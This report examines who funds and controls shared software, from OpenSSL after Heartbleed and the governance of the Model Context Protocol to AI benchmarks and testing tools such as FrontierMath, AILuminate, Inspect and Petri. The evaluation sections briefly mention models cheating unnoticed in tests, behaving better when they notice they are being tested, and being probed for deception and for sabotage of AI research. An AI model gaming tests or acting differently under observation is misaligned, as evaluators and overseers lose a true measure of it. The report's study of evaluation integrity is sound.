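OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts much of the traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 its developers disclosed a bug that became known as Heartbleed. The bug was in how OpenSSL handled the "heartbeat", a short message that one computer sends to check that another is still connected. The message contains some text and states its length, and the second computer sends the text back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. If an attacker sent the three letters "hat" and claimed that they were 500 characters long, the server returned "hat" and the next 497 characters in its memory, which could include somebody's password or the server's private key. An attacker could get up to 64 kilobytes with each request and could repeat the request. The faulty code had been in released versions for two years.

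Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, wrote a few days later that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. The project earned more from contracts, but only one developer, Stephen Henson, worked on it full time. The publicity brought in around 200 small donations within a week, worth about $9,000, which would pay one engineer for 11 days at the $300,000 a year assumed for the Lean FRO.

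Contract customers paid for features they needed or for help with government certification. None had a reason to order a careful review of code that seemed to work, which might have caught the missing check, and larger contracts wouldn't have changed that. A doctoral student had contributed the heartbeat feature, and Henson reviewed it and missed the mistake. Some of the richest companies in the world used OpenSSL, and each could reasonably have supposed that another was looking after it.

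Within three weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. A dozen companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Intel, each promised $100,000 a year for at least three years. Lerner and Tirole expected companies to form this kind of consortium when no single company benefits enough to pay alone, but this one formed only after a disaster. Representatives of the companies chose what to support, with advice from a board of developers. The first grants paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of OpenSSL's code. They also supported OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant machines, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step.

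The initiative paid for the work that OpenSSL's contracts had left out. The companies' money bought staff time, but OpenSSL's developers still decided what went into the project, and no company got a feature for its $100,000. Amazon and Google compete in most of their business, but neither gains if encryption fails, so they had little to disagree about. The companies might have found it much harder to agree on a new feature that suited one company's servers better than another's.

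### OpenSSF, Alpha-Omega and the AI companies' grants

The initiative's first pledges covered only three years. In August 2020 the Linux Foundation moved its work into a new membership foundation, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which runs training, standards and tools for many projects. Direct help for important projects now comes mainly through Alpha-Omega, a fund that Google and Microsoft started in 2022 with $5 million. "Alpha" was meant to give sustained help to the most critical projects, and "Omega" to run automated security checks on at least 10,000 others.

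AI companies have since joined the donors. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced grants totaling $12.5 million for open source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven donors belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind are part of the same group. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. The total is about ten times the annual amount that the dozen companies pledged in 2014.

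By then, AI had made the old problem more urgent, because models had become good at finding security bugs and maintainers, many of them volunteers, were getting more reports than they could sort through. Some of the donors sell these models, so they have good reason to pay to relieve a burden their own products helped create. Selling the models also gives them an interest in how the money is spent. A grant for AI tools that triage reports could return to a donor as revenue, while a grant for a second maintainer would not. Both bodies that manage the money depend on the donors for further funding.

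A grant of this kind can affect which projects get help first, but it doesn't give the donor any power over the projects' code. If a security engineer paid by Alpha-Omega proposes a bad fix, the maintainers can refuse it. The companies have more to gain from being present when maintainers design something new, as they were for the AI agent standards.

### What Anthropic, Block and OpenAI handed over

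The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation, a directed fund, on 9 December 2025. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) lists the founding projects. Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for messages between AI applications and outside tools or data. A calendar company that follows them can write one connector that works with Claude, ChatGPT and many other programs. OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for files that tell coding agents how to work on a particular project, and the payments company Block gave its agent framework, goose.

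The arrangement is a good test of how rival AI companies share control of something they all need, although none of the three is a verification tool. Many of the same companies would be obvious sponsors of a shared AI assurance tool.

Anthropic had released MCP as open source in November 2024, so anyone could already copy and change it. The donation mostly concerned the name and legal framework. MCP now belongs to LF Projects, LLC, a Linux Foundation company that was once the registered owner of the seL4 trademark, though contributors keep the copyright in what they write. Any change to MCP's governance needs LF Projects' approval, so Anthropic can no longer rewrite the rules alone or close the project to a competitor.

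MCP's governance hardly changed. The project had formal rules from July 2025, five months before the foundation existed. Its announcement said that "for MCP little changes" and that the same maintainers would keep making decisions about the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, investments, new members and new projects, and each project keeps full autonomy over its technical direction.

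### Eight seats, all taken

Current fees come from the Agentic AI Foundation's price list, for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Member | Annual fee | Place on the governing board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000, no places available | One guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected seat for all Gold members together |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | No guaranteed seat |
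| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None, and no vote |

The eight Platinum members at the launch were Anthropic, Block, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's board page listed directors from all of these except Block, along with Zhong Wu of the online shopping company Shopify, who represents the Gold members. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chairs the board. April Kyle Nassi of Google is treasurer and also represents Google on the Linux Foundation's board.

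At these prices, the eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million a year. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), the chair named 18 new Gold members, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and Red Hat. At the list price, those 18 pay $3.6 million a year and share a single seat with the other Gold members. Power on this board therefore depends less on how much a company pays than on whether it was there at the beginning. The seL4 Foundation has the opposite weakness, since five new Premium members could take over its board. The AAIF's cap of eight Platinum members prevents such a takeover, but it also stops a company with a new and better idea of what the foundation should fund from buying or earning a permanent seat.

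The membership has grown quickly anyway. Nalley counted 146 members in February, and EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) gives 247 for August and 305 for October. None of the 159 organisations that joined after February got a guaranteed seat, because of the limit on Platinum places.

The separation between money and technical judgement is also less complete than the launch announcement suggests. Nalley writes that the board appointed a Technical Committee with one representative of each Platinum member. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, so the companies with seats on the budget board also judge which projects may join. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings or the recordings. But the committee doesn't approve changes to MCP's code, where the most important decisions are made.

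### Who can change the protocol

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance rules, individuals hold power and companies have no reserved places. Maintainers look after particular parts of MCP. Core maintainers steer the specification, can overrule maintainers by majority vote, and have administrative access to all of the code. Two lead maintainers, each called a "Benevolent Dictator for Life" in the rules (a common joke title in free software), have the final word. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers.

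Both of MCP's lead maintainers work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra co-created MCP there, and Den Delimarsky, already a core maintainer, joined him as lead maintainer in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Two of the six other core maintainers, Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton, also work for Anthropic. Another is OpenAI's Nick Cooper, who sits on the foundation's governing board and so has a vote on both the budget and the protocol.

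If OpenAI, Google and everyone else in the group decided that Anthropic's employees had too much power, they would need a lead maintainer to propose a change to the governance rules. Only leads can do this, so one of the two would have to propose limiting their own authority. Two thirds of the core maintainers would then have to agree. There are eight, including the leads, so the change would need six votes, and any three of the four maintainers from Anthropic could block it. LF Projects would also have to approve the change, but the rules don't let it propose one.

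This design has two advantages. First, each role belongs to a person, who would keep it after moving to a competitor, so Anthropic could lose its majority at the top through an ordinary resignation and would be unable to appoint a replacement maintainer. Second, a protocol needs someone who can reject proposals, because a committee of eight rivals might accept every company's favourite feature, and small developers would then have to implement all of them.

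Still, the foundation has mostly protected MCP from everyone except Anthropic, its original owner. Chairing the board does not let Amazon add anything to the specification that Soria Parra, an Anthropic employee, opposes. Anthropic does not need the board's help, and its director there, Linzy McCartney, is an intellectual property lawyer. If the two companies disagreed about the protocol, Soria Parra would decide under the governance rules.

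### MCP's first year in the foundation

The clearest success so far is MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool send back a chart or form that the user can work with inside the conversation. It came out on 26 January 2026 and combined ideas from OpenAI's software and a community project. OpenAI and Anthropic had published a joint proposal in November 2025, before the foundation opened, so Nalley's argument that the neutral foundation made their collaboration possible is doubtful. A promise of neutrality may have helped persuade OpenAI to commit, but rivals could already work together on a protocol that Anthropic owned.

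MCP's agenda has moved towards the needs of companies that run it on a large scale. In July its maintainers removed sessions from the protocol. Under the old design, a server had to keep a record of each connection, so a user's second request had to reach the same machine as the first, or one that shared its records. Now any machine can answer any request, which makes it much easier to spread the work across many machines. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all rent out machines and have Platinum seats, but there is no evidence that the board asked for this change, which anyone with a popular MCP server would have wanted.

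Soria Parra and Delimarsky report in *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) that the core maintainers developed the next plan with the other maintainers and the project's working groups. One of its five priorities is "agent identity and enterprise-ready security". A person usually approves an agent's access in a browser, which doesn't work when the agent runs overnight on a company's servers. The other priorities include better tools for developers and ways for a server to notify an agent when something happens. These look like the priorities of engineers who run agents for big customers. Fee-paying members may agree with them, but they could have helped set them without paying, by sending an engineer to a working group.

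Some of the year's changes helped outsiders. Working groups now do the initial sorting of proposals in their own areas, and the maintainers adopted a written path from contributor to maintainer and a policy for retiring old features. In November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced two releases a year, so people no longer have to work out the schedule from meeting notes and discussion threads. A published timetable helps outsiders more than employees of a lead company, who hear about delays from colleagues.

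The MCP project counted more than 90 million downloads of its main developer kits in November 2025. A year later, *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported more than 700 million downloads in the latest 30 days and more than 2,500 contributors since the launch. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so the number of people using it has surely grown less, and nobody can say how much of that growth MCP would have had without the foundation. But Anthropic's continued control clearly didn't drive users away.

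The foundation grew from three projects to ten. In October it accepted Agent Skills from Anthropic, Open Responses from OpenAI, OpenEnv from the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenSandbox from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neither Hugging Face nor Alibaba has a seat on the board, so the Technical Committee doesn't admit only its own members' projects. In the Agentic AI Foundation's announcement (2026), its chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, promises neutral governance "with no single company controlling the outcome". This is a fair description of the governing board but a much less accurate one of MCP, where two people with the same employer can veto everything.

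OpenEnv is relevant to AI assurance because it provides shared environments in which developers train and test agents. A mistake in an environment could mislead outsiders about an agent's abilities, so users will need to know who can change an environment after agents have been tested in it.

### Who writes the code

Linux is the best-known case of rival companies writing software together. In their 2017 report for the Linux Foundation, Jonathan Corbet and Greg Kroah-Hartman traced recent changes in the Linux kernel to the employers of the people who wrote them. Intel employees wrote the most, about 13%, while Red Hat employees wrote about 7% and developers known to be unpaid wrote about 8%. Companies paid for most of the work, but no single company was responsible for close to half of it. The order of the companies has changed since then, but the mix of employers makes it hard for any one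 of them to control Linux.

The Linux Foundation's budget pays for little of the work on the Linux kernel. The foundation forecast spending $8.4 million on the kernel in 2025, under 3% of its total spending and enough to pay 28 engineers $300,000 each. Thousands of people contribute to the kernel in a typical year. If the foundation stopped funding it, most development would continue, because companies pay their own employees to do it.

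OpenStack, free software for running a cloud computing service, is a less reassuring example. By 2016 about 200 firms were contributing to it, many of them direct competitors (*Cooperation among competitors in the open-source arena*, 2016). HP and Rackspace, for instance, both sold cloud services based on it. An independent foundation governed the project. *Corporate dominance in open source ecosystems* (2022), by Yuxia Zhang and colleagues, took a measure economists use to tell whether one firm controls a market and applied it to the changes companies made to each of OpenStack's code repositories over successive versions. One company dominated in more than 73% of the repositories. In each version, about a quarter of the companies dominated at least one repository.

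A project can look balanced as a whole and still have a dominant company in every part. Suppose ten companies each maintain one of ten repositories of equal size. Each company writes 80% of the changes in its own repository and divides the rest of its work equally among the other nine. Every company then writes 10% of the project, but each repository still gets 80% of its changes from one employer. If that employer leaves, the people who understand the code probably leave too.

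Zhang and colleagues found that repositories dominated by one company were less likely to survive. This fits the worry about depending on one company, but it doesn't prove that dominance causes projects to fail. One of their five patterns is the "last remaining" company, which dominates because everyone else has already left. A repository that few people need would also have few contributors and a short life, whoever employed those contributors.

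In another study of OpenStack, Zhang and a different group of colleagues analysed 18 versions and surveyed developers to learn about companies that left. About 12% of the companies in each version were gone by the next one, and in later versions more companies left than joined. Companies most often left for reasons of their own, having either achieved what they wanted from OpenStack or given up on it. They had usually contributed less intensively than those that stayed. That is somewhat reassuring, though losing one heavy contributor could do more damage than losing twenty light ones.

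A foundation's effect on who takes part is harder to study, because companies choose when to hand over a project. Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle studied PyTorch, which Meta gave to the Linux Foundation in 2022. Afterwards, Meta's contributions fell and those of outside companies rose. The increase came from companies whose products complement PyTorch, such as chip makers, and not from companies that mainly use it. A chip maker has a strong reason to make sure PyTorch runs well on its chips, but it may be reluctant to send engineers while a possible competitor controls the code. Companies that just use PyTorch have less reason to contribute, because they can keep using it for free.

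The change of governance did have an effect there, but it partly replaced one set of commercial interests with another. Giving more than one company a say is probably an improvement, but it still leaves out users who can't spare an engineer, and formal neutrality did not bring them in.

### Fees and salaries

The strongest argument for separating money from technical decisions is that a company can't simply buy a change to MCP for $350,000. At least under the written rules, a maintainer can refuse a Platinum member's proposal without risking the project's place in the foundation. Other companies also have some assurance that the owner won't suddenly change the licence. OpenSSL shows how useful pooled money can be when a project needs people and the donors don't need anything in particular.

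The $350,000 fee buys a company one of about nine votes on a budget. For less than that, the company could employ an engineer for a year. The engineer can join the working groups, write proposals, fix other people's bugs and, after a year or two of good work, become a maintainer. None of this is corrupt, and most of it is what a project wants. But if the company cares about what the software does, it is better off paying the salary than the fee, and a rule about fees wouldn't restrict such hiring.

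The objection can be overstated, because maintainers care about their standing with other contributors, and where many employers take part, they also watch each other. Linux has this protection and MCP has some of it, since engineers from competing companies read the same proposals. The protection is weakest in the small, dull parts of a project that only one company maintains. In a verification tool, those parts might well include the code that decides whether a test has passed.

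Who employs the engineers also affects their priorities. In 2014 the Core Infrastructure Initiative's grants paid for developers who worked for OpenSSL, so a developer choosing between a donor's request and a boring bug did not report to the donor. The Initiative could instead have asked Google and Microsoft to lend OpenSSL two of their own staff. That would have cost the companies about the same, and the code might have been just as good, but the two engineers would have had managers at Google and Microsoft with other plans for their time.

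## AI evaluation tools: FrontierMath, AILuminate and Inspect

AI companies also help pay for tests of their own models, called AI evaluations, or benchmarks when the same test is given to many models. Few outsiders can recheck a benchmark score the way they can a Lean proof, so a company that funds a test may be able to influence the result itself.

To check a company's claim that its model correctly answered 60 of 100 hard questions, you would need the questions, the right answers, the exact version of the model and its settings. Testers usually keep the questions secret because once the answers are on the internet, they end up in the next model's training data, and the model can pass by remembering them. But secrecy means that everyone else has to trust whoever holds the questions.

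Suppose two models can each solve half of a test's 100 questions, but the developer of one saw 20 of the answers in advance. If its model has learned those answers, it gets all 20 right, along with half of the other 80. It scores 60 and the other model scores 50, even if the testers run the test fairly. A sponsor can gain, too, by paying for a test of something its models do well. Test conditions also affect scores, because a model tends to do better with more time, better tools or more attempts.

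### The questions OpenAI owned

On 8 November 2024, the research non-profit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished maths problems with answers that a program can check. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

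The terms became public a month later, in January 2025, after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement and Epoch AI responded with *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, including competitors such as Google and Anthropic.

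Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. It asked before the November launch and got permission in time for the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Mathematicians who would have objected to writing problems for OpenAI therefore had no chance to refuse.

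The day after FrontierMath's launch, Jason Rute asked in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) what Epoch AI was, why it was making a benchmark and how it would maintain it. He was thinking of miniF2F, an older set of maths problems that had split into several poorly maintained versions after its creators left OpenAI.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted the mistake, writing, "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent". Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make both public. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3. Epoch and OpenAI had only a verbal agreement about how OpenAI could use the data, and one LessWrong commenter pointed out that breaking a written promise would carry more legal risk.

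### What the held-out problems can detect

Epoch's main safeguard is a set of 50 problems whose solutions it withholds from OpenAI. If a model has learned the answers, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on these 50. The economist Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still get the text of the 50 problems. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection has some force, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar ones.

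Epoch went further with Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems. It kept back 20 of these 48 problems completely, including the text. Two Epoch newsletters, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, compare OpenAI's models on the two kinds of problem:

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
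| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The Tier 4 results are the opposite of what cheating would produce, though the held-out problems may be easier. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, a gap in Tiers 1–3 would have to reach about 15 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison can detect memorised answers but could easily miss a modest advantage.

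Who ran the test made a larger difference. On 18 April 2025 Epoch published a score of about 10% for o3, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version in December and that the problem set had changed since. A smaller model, o3-mini, scored 32% in OpenAI's tests and 11% in Epoch's. A reader of the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* found it exhausting that nobody could get a clear answer about how well a model did. Such gaps can arise without dishonesty, because a developer knows how to get the best out of its model and has good reason to do so. But the public then compares the developer's result with scores that rival models got in someone else's tests.

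### Errors in a secret exam

In 2024 Epoch had a second group of reviewers check a random sample of FrontierMath problems, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. By May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the original problems had errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, which left 338.

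Secrecy probably made these errors harder to find. Thousands of mathematicians might have looked at an open collection, and some would have complained about a wrong answer. Outsiders could see only 12 FrontierMath problems. If the official answer was wrong in most of the faulty cases, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only around 60%. A model that had memorised the official answers could have scored higher by repeating the mistakes.

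Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists OpenAI as the client for a FrontierMath data audit in 2026, so the company that owned the benchmark also paid for work on correcting it. The results suggest that paying for the audit didn't get OpenAI a better score. The ranking of models hardly changed, and the new leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best evidence that Epoch's results don't depend on its client is that Epoch published a rival's lead and an o3 score less than half the announced figure.

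Epoch also has enough other funding to risk displeasing OpenAI. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 and about $48 million in total since 2022. Epoch doesn't publish what OpenAI has paid, so outsiders can't compare the two amounts. Epoch has also done paid work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. Its stated policy is to prefer partners who leave it full editorial independence over what it publishes.

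OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. The best models score near 90%, so the older problems are less useful for ranking new models. Publishing those problems would be the natural next step, so that everyone could see what the models had solved, but under the 2025 terms Epoch would need OpenAI's permission.

### Tests that Lean can mark

Epoch has since made two benchmarks from unsolved problems, which have no known answers for a sponsor to see. It launched *FrontierMath: Open Problems* in July 2026, after a pilot that Schmidt Sciences paid for. The answer to each problem is hard to find but easy to check, such as a whole-number solution to an equation, and each problem comes with a program, called a verifier, that checks it. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch is the sole owner and sells access to the verifiers to anyone. OpenAI was the only buyer at the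 launch.

A company with a verifier can try a problem thousands of times in private and announce only the success. This is less serious than seeing exam answers in advance, because a correct solution is a real discovery however many attempts it took. But the verifiers can be wrong. Some accept strong numerical evidence without a full proof, and Epoch removed two problems in July because their verifiers weren't good enough at recognising correct solutions.

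Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a stricter test that September. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Fifty of the statements came from Google DeepMind's public collection. Comparator, the Lean FRO's tool, checks each proof, and the AI agent runs on Inspect, the British government's testing software. Epoch published the code and the statements online, so anyone can repeat the test for about $20,000 per model. Sponsors with different interests paid for the test's parts, and none of them can make the Lean kernel accept a wrong proof.

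Yet the score depends on decisions that Lean can't check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) allowed each model one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Astra disproved another conjecture in the same run, but this cost $405 and didn't count. With a limit of $500, its score would have been 4%. After more attempts with larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000, it had solved five.

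A proof checker makes each verdict trustworthy, but the testers still decide what the total score means, partly by choosing the problems. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and Bloom admits that the list leans towards his favourite topics. One idea is unlikely to settle all seven, but a model that found such an idea would gain 10 percentage points. A sponsor who wanted to help a particular model could therefore try to influence the list.

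### AILuminate and its working group

AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to someone who is trying to get one. MLCommons launched it on 4 December 2024. SiliconANGLE's *MLCommons releases new AILuminate benchmark for measuring AI model safety* (2024) describes MLCommons as an industry consortium backed by several dozen technology companies. MLCommons is legally a trade association, like the Linux Foundation, and it also asks for outside funding in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Its partners include the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singaporean government agency, and Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry.

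The working group behind the test included experts from Google, Intel, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Researchers from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven also took part, as did people from civil society. Anyone can join as a volunteer, without previous experience, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* page. But a volunteer from a small charity has to find time for meetings that a company can pay somebody to attend every time.

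This group published a trial version, 0.5, collected comments on it, and chose twelve hazard categories for version 1.0, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, defamation, privacy, and unqualified medical or legal advice. These harms worry the public, and companies already train their models to avoid them. None of the categories covers a model that deceives its own developers or sabotages their work. That behavior would be harder to test for, and failing the test would be more embarrassing for a company.

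MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes how MLCommons grades chatbots. Several suppliers write prompts from the point of view of different kinds of user who might ask for something dangerous. MLCommons keeps the official prompts hidden, sends them to the chatbot and records its replies. Other AI models, called evaluators, then flag replies as breaking the written standard. The share of replies flagged determines which of five grades the chatbot gets, from Poor to Excellent. To get Excellent, a chatbot must break the standard in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies. The lower grades depend on how it compares with a pair of smaller openly available models. If those break the standard in 2% of replies, for example, a chatbot must stay below 1% for Very Good and gets Poor above 6%.

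The evaluators can therefore affect a grade as much as the chatbot does. On a test with 12,000 prompts, for example, a chatbot would need fewer than 12 bad replies to earn an Excellent. If the evaluators wrongly flag 1 in 200 harmless replies, even a perfect chatbot will get about 60 false alarms and miss the top grade. If they make fewer mistakes on the style of one company's models, those models will get a better grade without being any safer.

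MLCommons describes the same procedure for every system and mentions no exception for members. Its first results didn't follow membership in any obvious way. Models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft received Very Good ratings, while Meta's largest model received only Good, although Meta had people in the working group. The only Poor rating went to OLMo, a research model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Members do have an advantage before testing, because their staff know the categories and the standard before anyone else and can prepare their models for them.

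MLCommons mostly makes tests of how fast computers run AI software. A consortium of rivals works well for those, because Intel would object at once to a rule that favoured Nvidia. Rivalry should also keep AILuminate fair between members, but every member gains if the test is a little easier for everyone. Nobody involved has a commercial reason to object to that, so the academics and civil society groups have to. No model got Excellent in the first grades, which suggests that the group did not weaken the test.

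### Inspect and the British government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, software for running evaluations, in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. To test whether a model can break into a computer, for instance, the dataset would describe the target and contain the secret file the model has to find. The solver would give the model its tools and let it work, and the scorer would compare the model's answer with the contents of the file. Inspect logs each step, so another researcher can see whether the model found the file or guessed.

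Funding Inspect is much more like funding Lean than funding FrontierMath, because Inspect leaves the choice of questions to whoever writes the evaluation. Inspect also has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code (Interoperable Europe's *Inspect*).

Many of the people who check AI companies now depend on Inspect. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors, up from about 50 in 2024. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code. AISI also reported early contributions from leading AI laboratories, without naming them. A company that contributes to Inspect could make tests more convenient for its own models, though other users can read the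 changes.

The institute's purpose has already changed once. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) uses its earlier name. In February 2025 the government renamed it and told it to focus on security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This had little effect on Inspect, which can run tests of bias as well as tests of hacking, but it meant that someone else would have to write and maintain the tests of bias.

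A funding shortfall did more damage to Inspect Evals, a companion project that collects ready-made tests for Inspect. The non-profit Arcadia Impact ran the project under contract to AISI. In a funding appeal in autumn 2025, Arcadia said it had asked for enough money to increase its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3. It got enough for only 1.2, because AISI's budget was tight and the new contract had to include value added tax. Arcadia expected to have less than two thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer bug reports and review changes promptly. It sought $50,000 to cover the gap until it found more funders.

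Neglect has worse consequences for tests than for proofs, because an outdated evaluation can keep running and give the wrong score, whereas Isabelle rejects an outdated seL4 proof. Arcadia's users had found tests with badly configured tools and models that cheated unnoticed. Tests could also behave differently after an update to another program they relied on. People at AISI and its American counterpart were using these tests in work that included checking models before release.

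Arcadia got its $50,000, partly from two AI safety researchers with charitable money to give away. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, gave $10,000 and argued that a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions. Neel Nanda, who works for Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000 and also wanted a larger funder to take over. The rescue was useful, but it depended on a few people happening to notice a small gap in a government budget.

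Inspect Evals has since grown to more than 200 tests. *inspect-evals 0.30.0* lists its maintainer as Generality Labs, a London non-profit that accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can still report faults or list tests they maintain themselves.

If the British government lost interest in AI, the main Inspect software would probably survive. Its creator, JJ Allaire, has already left to found Meridian Labs, a non-profit for AI evaluation, and other users have the staff to fix bugs. AISI's researchers and its access to unreleased models would be much harder to replace.

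### Petri and Promptfoo

Anthropic built Petri to test AI models for bad behaviour such as deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. The user writes a short instruction, for example to put the model in charge of a company's email and let it discover a fraud. An AI model called the auditor plays the other people and the computer systems in the scenario, and the model under test responds. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* describes the tool's launch in October 2025, for which the company ran 111 such instructions on 14 leading models from several developers.

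Petri has no answer key for a sponsor to steal, so the main concern is the model used as the judge. If Claude judges a test of Claude, the company being tested has also supplied the judge. Claude may grade Claude models more strictly or more leniently than other judges would. Because Petri is open, users can check for this by giving the same transcripts to judges from other companies.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. Anthropic said this would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. By then, Petri had been part of the assessment of every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI, a government body that was supposed to check companies including Anthropic, was also relying on Anthropic's tool to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

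Anthropic compared the transfer to its donation of MCP, but it has given up more control this time. Its employees still make the final decisions about MCP, whereas Meridian now develops Petri. Anthropic didn't say who would pay for that work. If Anthropic became Meridian's main donor, Petri's developers would no longer work for Anthropic but would still depend on its money.

The new version also makes outsiders more dependent on the companies in one way. Models often notice they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. An add-on called Dish makes the test more realistic by using the instructions and software from a real product. A company has these for its own products, but an outside tester may have to ask for them.

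In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes a popular open-source program for testing AI applications. Businesses use the program to compare models and look for security holes, such as a customer service bot that reveals another customer's order. They choose the tests and see the results themselves, so OpenAI can't simply change a score. But OpenAI would decide which attacks the program tries by default and which models it supports best, even though a business may use it to choose between OpenAI and a competitor. The existing code has an MIT licence, so a rival could start its own version if OpenAI neglected the program.

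### Who can publish a bad result

| Tool | Who chooses what is tested | Who sees the answers | Who can publish a bad result | Who could carry on if the payer left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–4 | Epoch and the mathematicians it pays | Epoch, and OpenAI for most problems | Epoch, for any company's model | Epoch, but it can't freely share OpenAI's problems |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Thomas Bloom | Nobody until someone solves a problem | Anyone who can afford the run | Anyone |
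| AILuminate | The MLCommons working group | No fixed answers; evaluator models apply the standard | MLCommons, for the official test | The other members |
| Inspect | Whoever writes the evaluation | Whoever writes the evaluation | Anyone who runs it | Meridian Labs and other users |
| Petri | The user | No answers; a judge model scores | Anyone who runs it | Meridian Labs, if it has other funders |
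| Promptfoo | The user, starting from OpenAI's defaults | The user | The user | Anyone willing to maintain a copy |

Evaluators need access to a model, and until it goes on sale, the company that made it decides who can test it. After that, anyone with an account can usually test it and publish the results. Epoch had early access to GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI could have refused it without breaking any rule about benchmarks. An evaluator that wants its results ready on launch day, when people pay attention, therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Epoch's score for o3, which was lower than OpenAI's, came out almost four months later.

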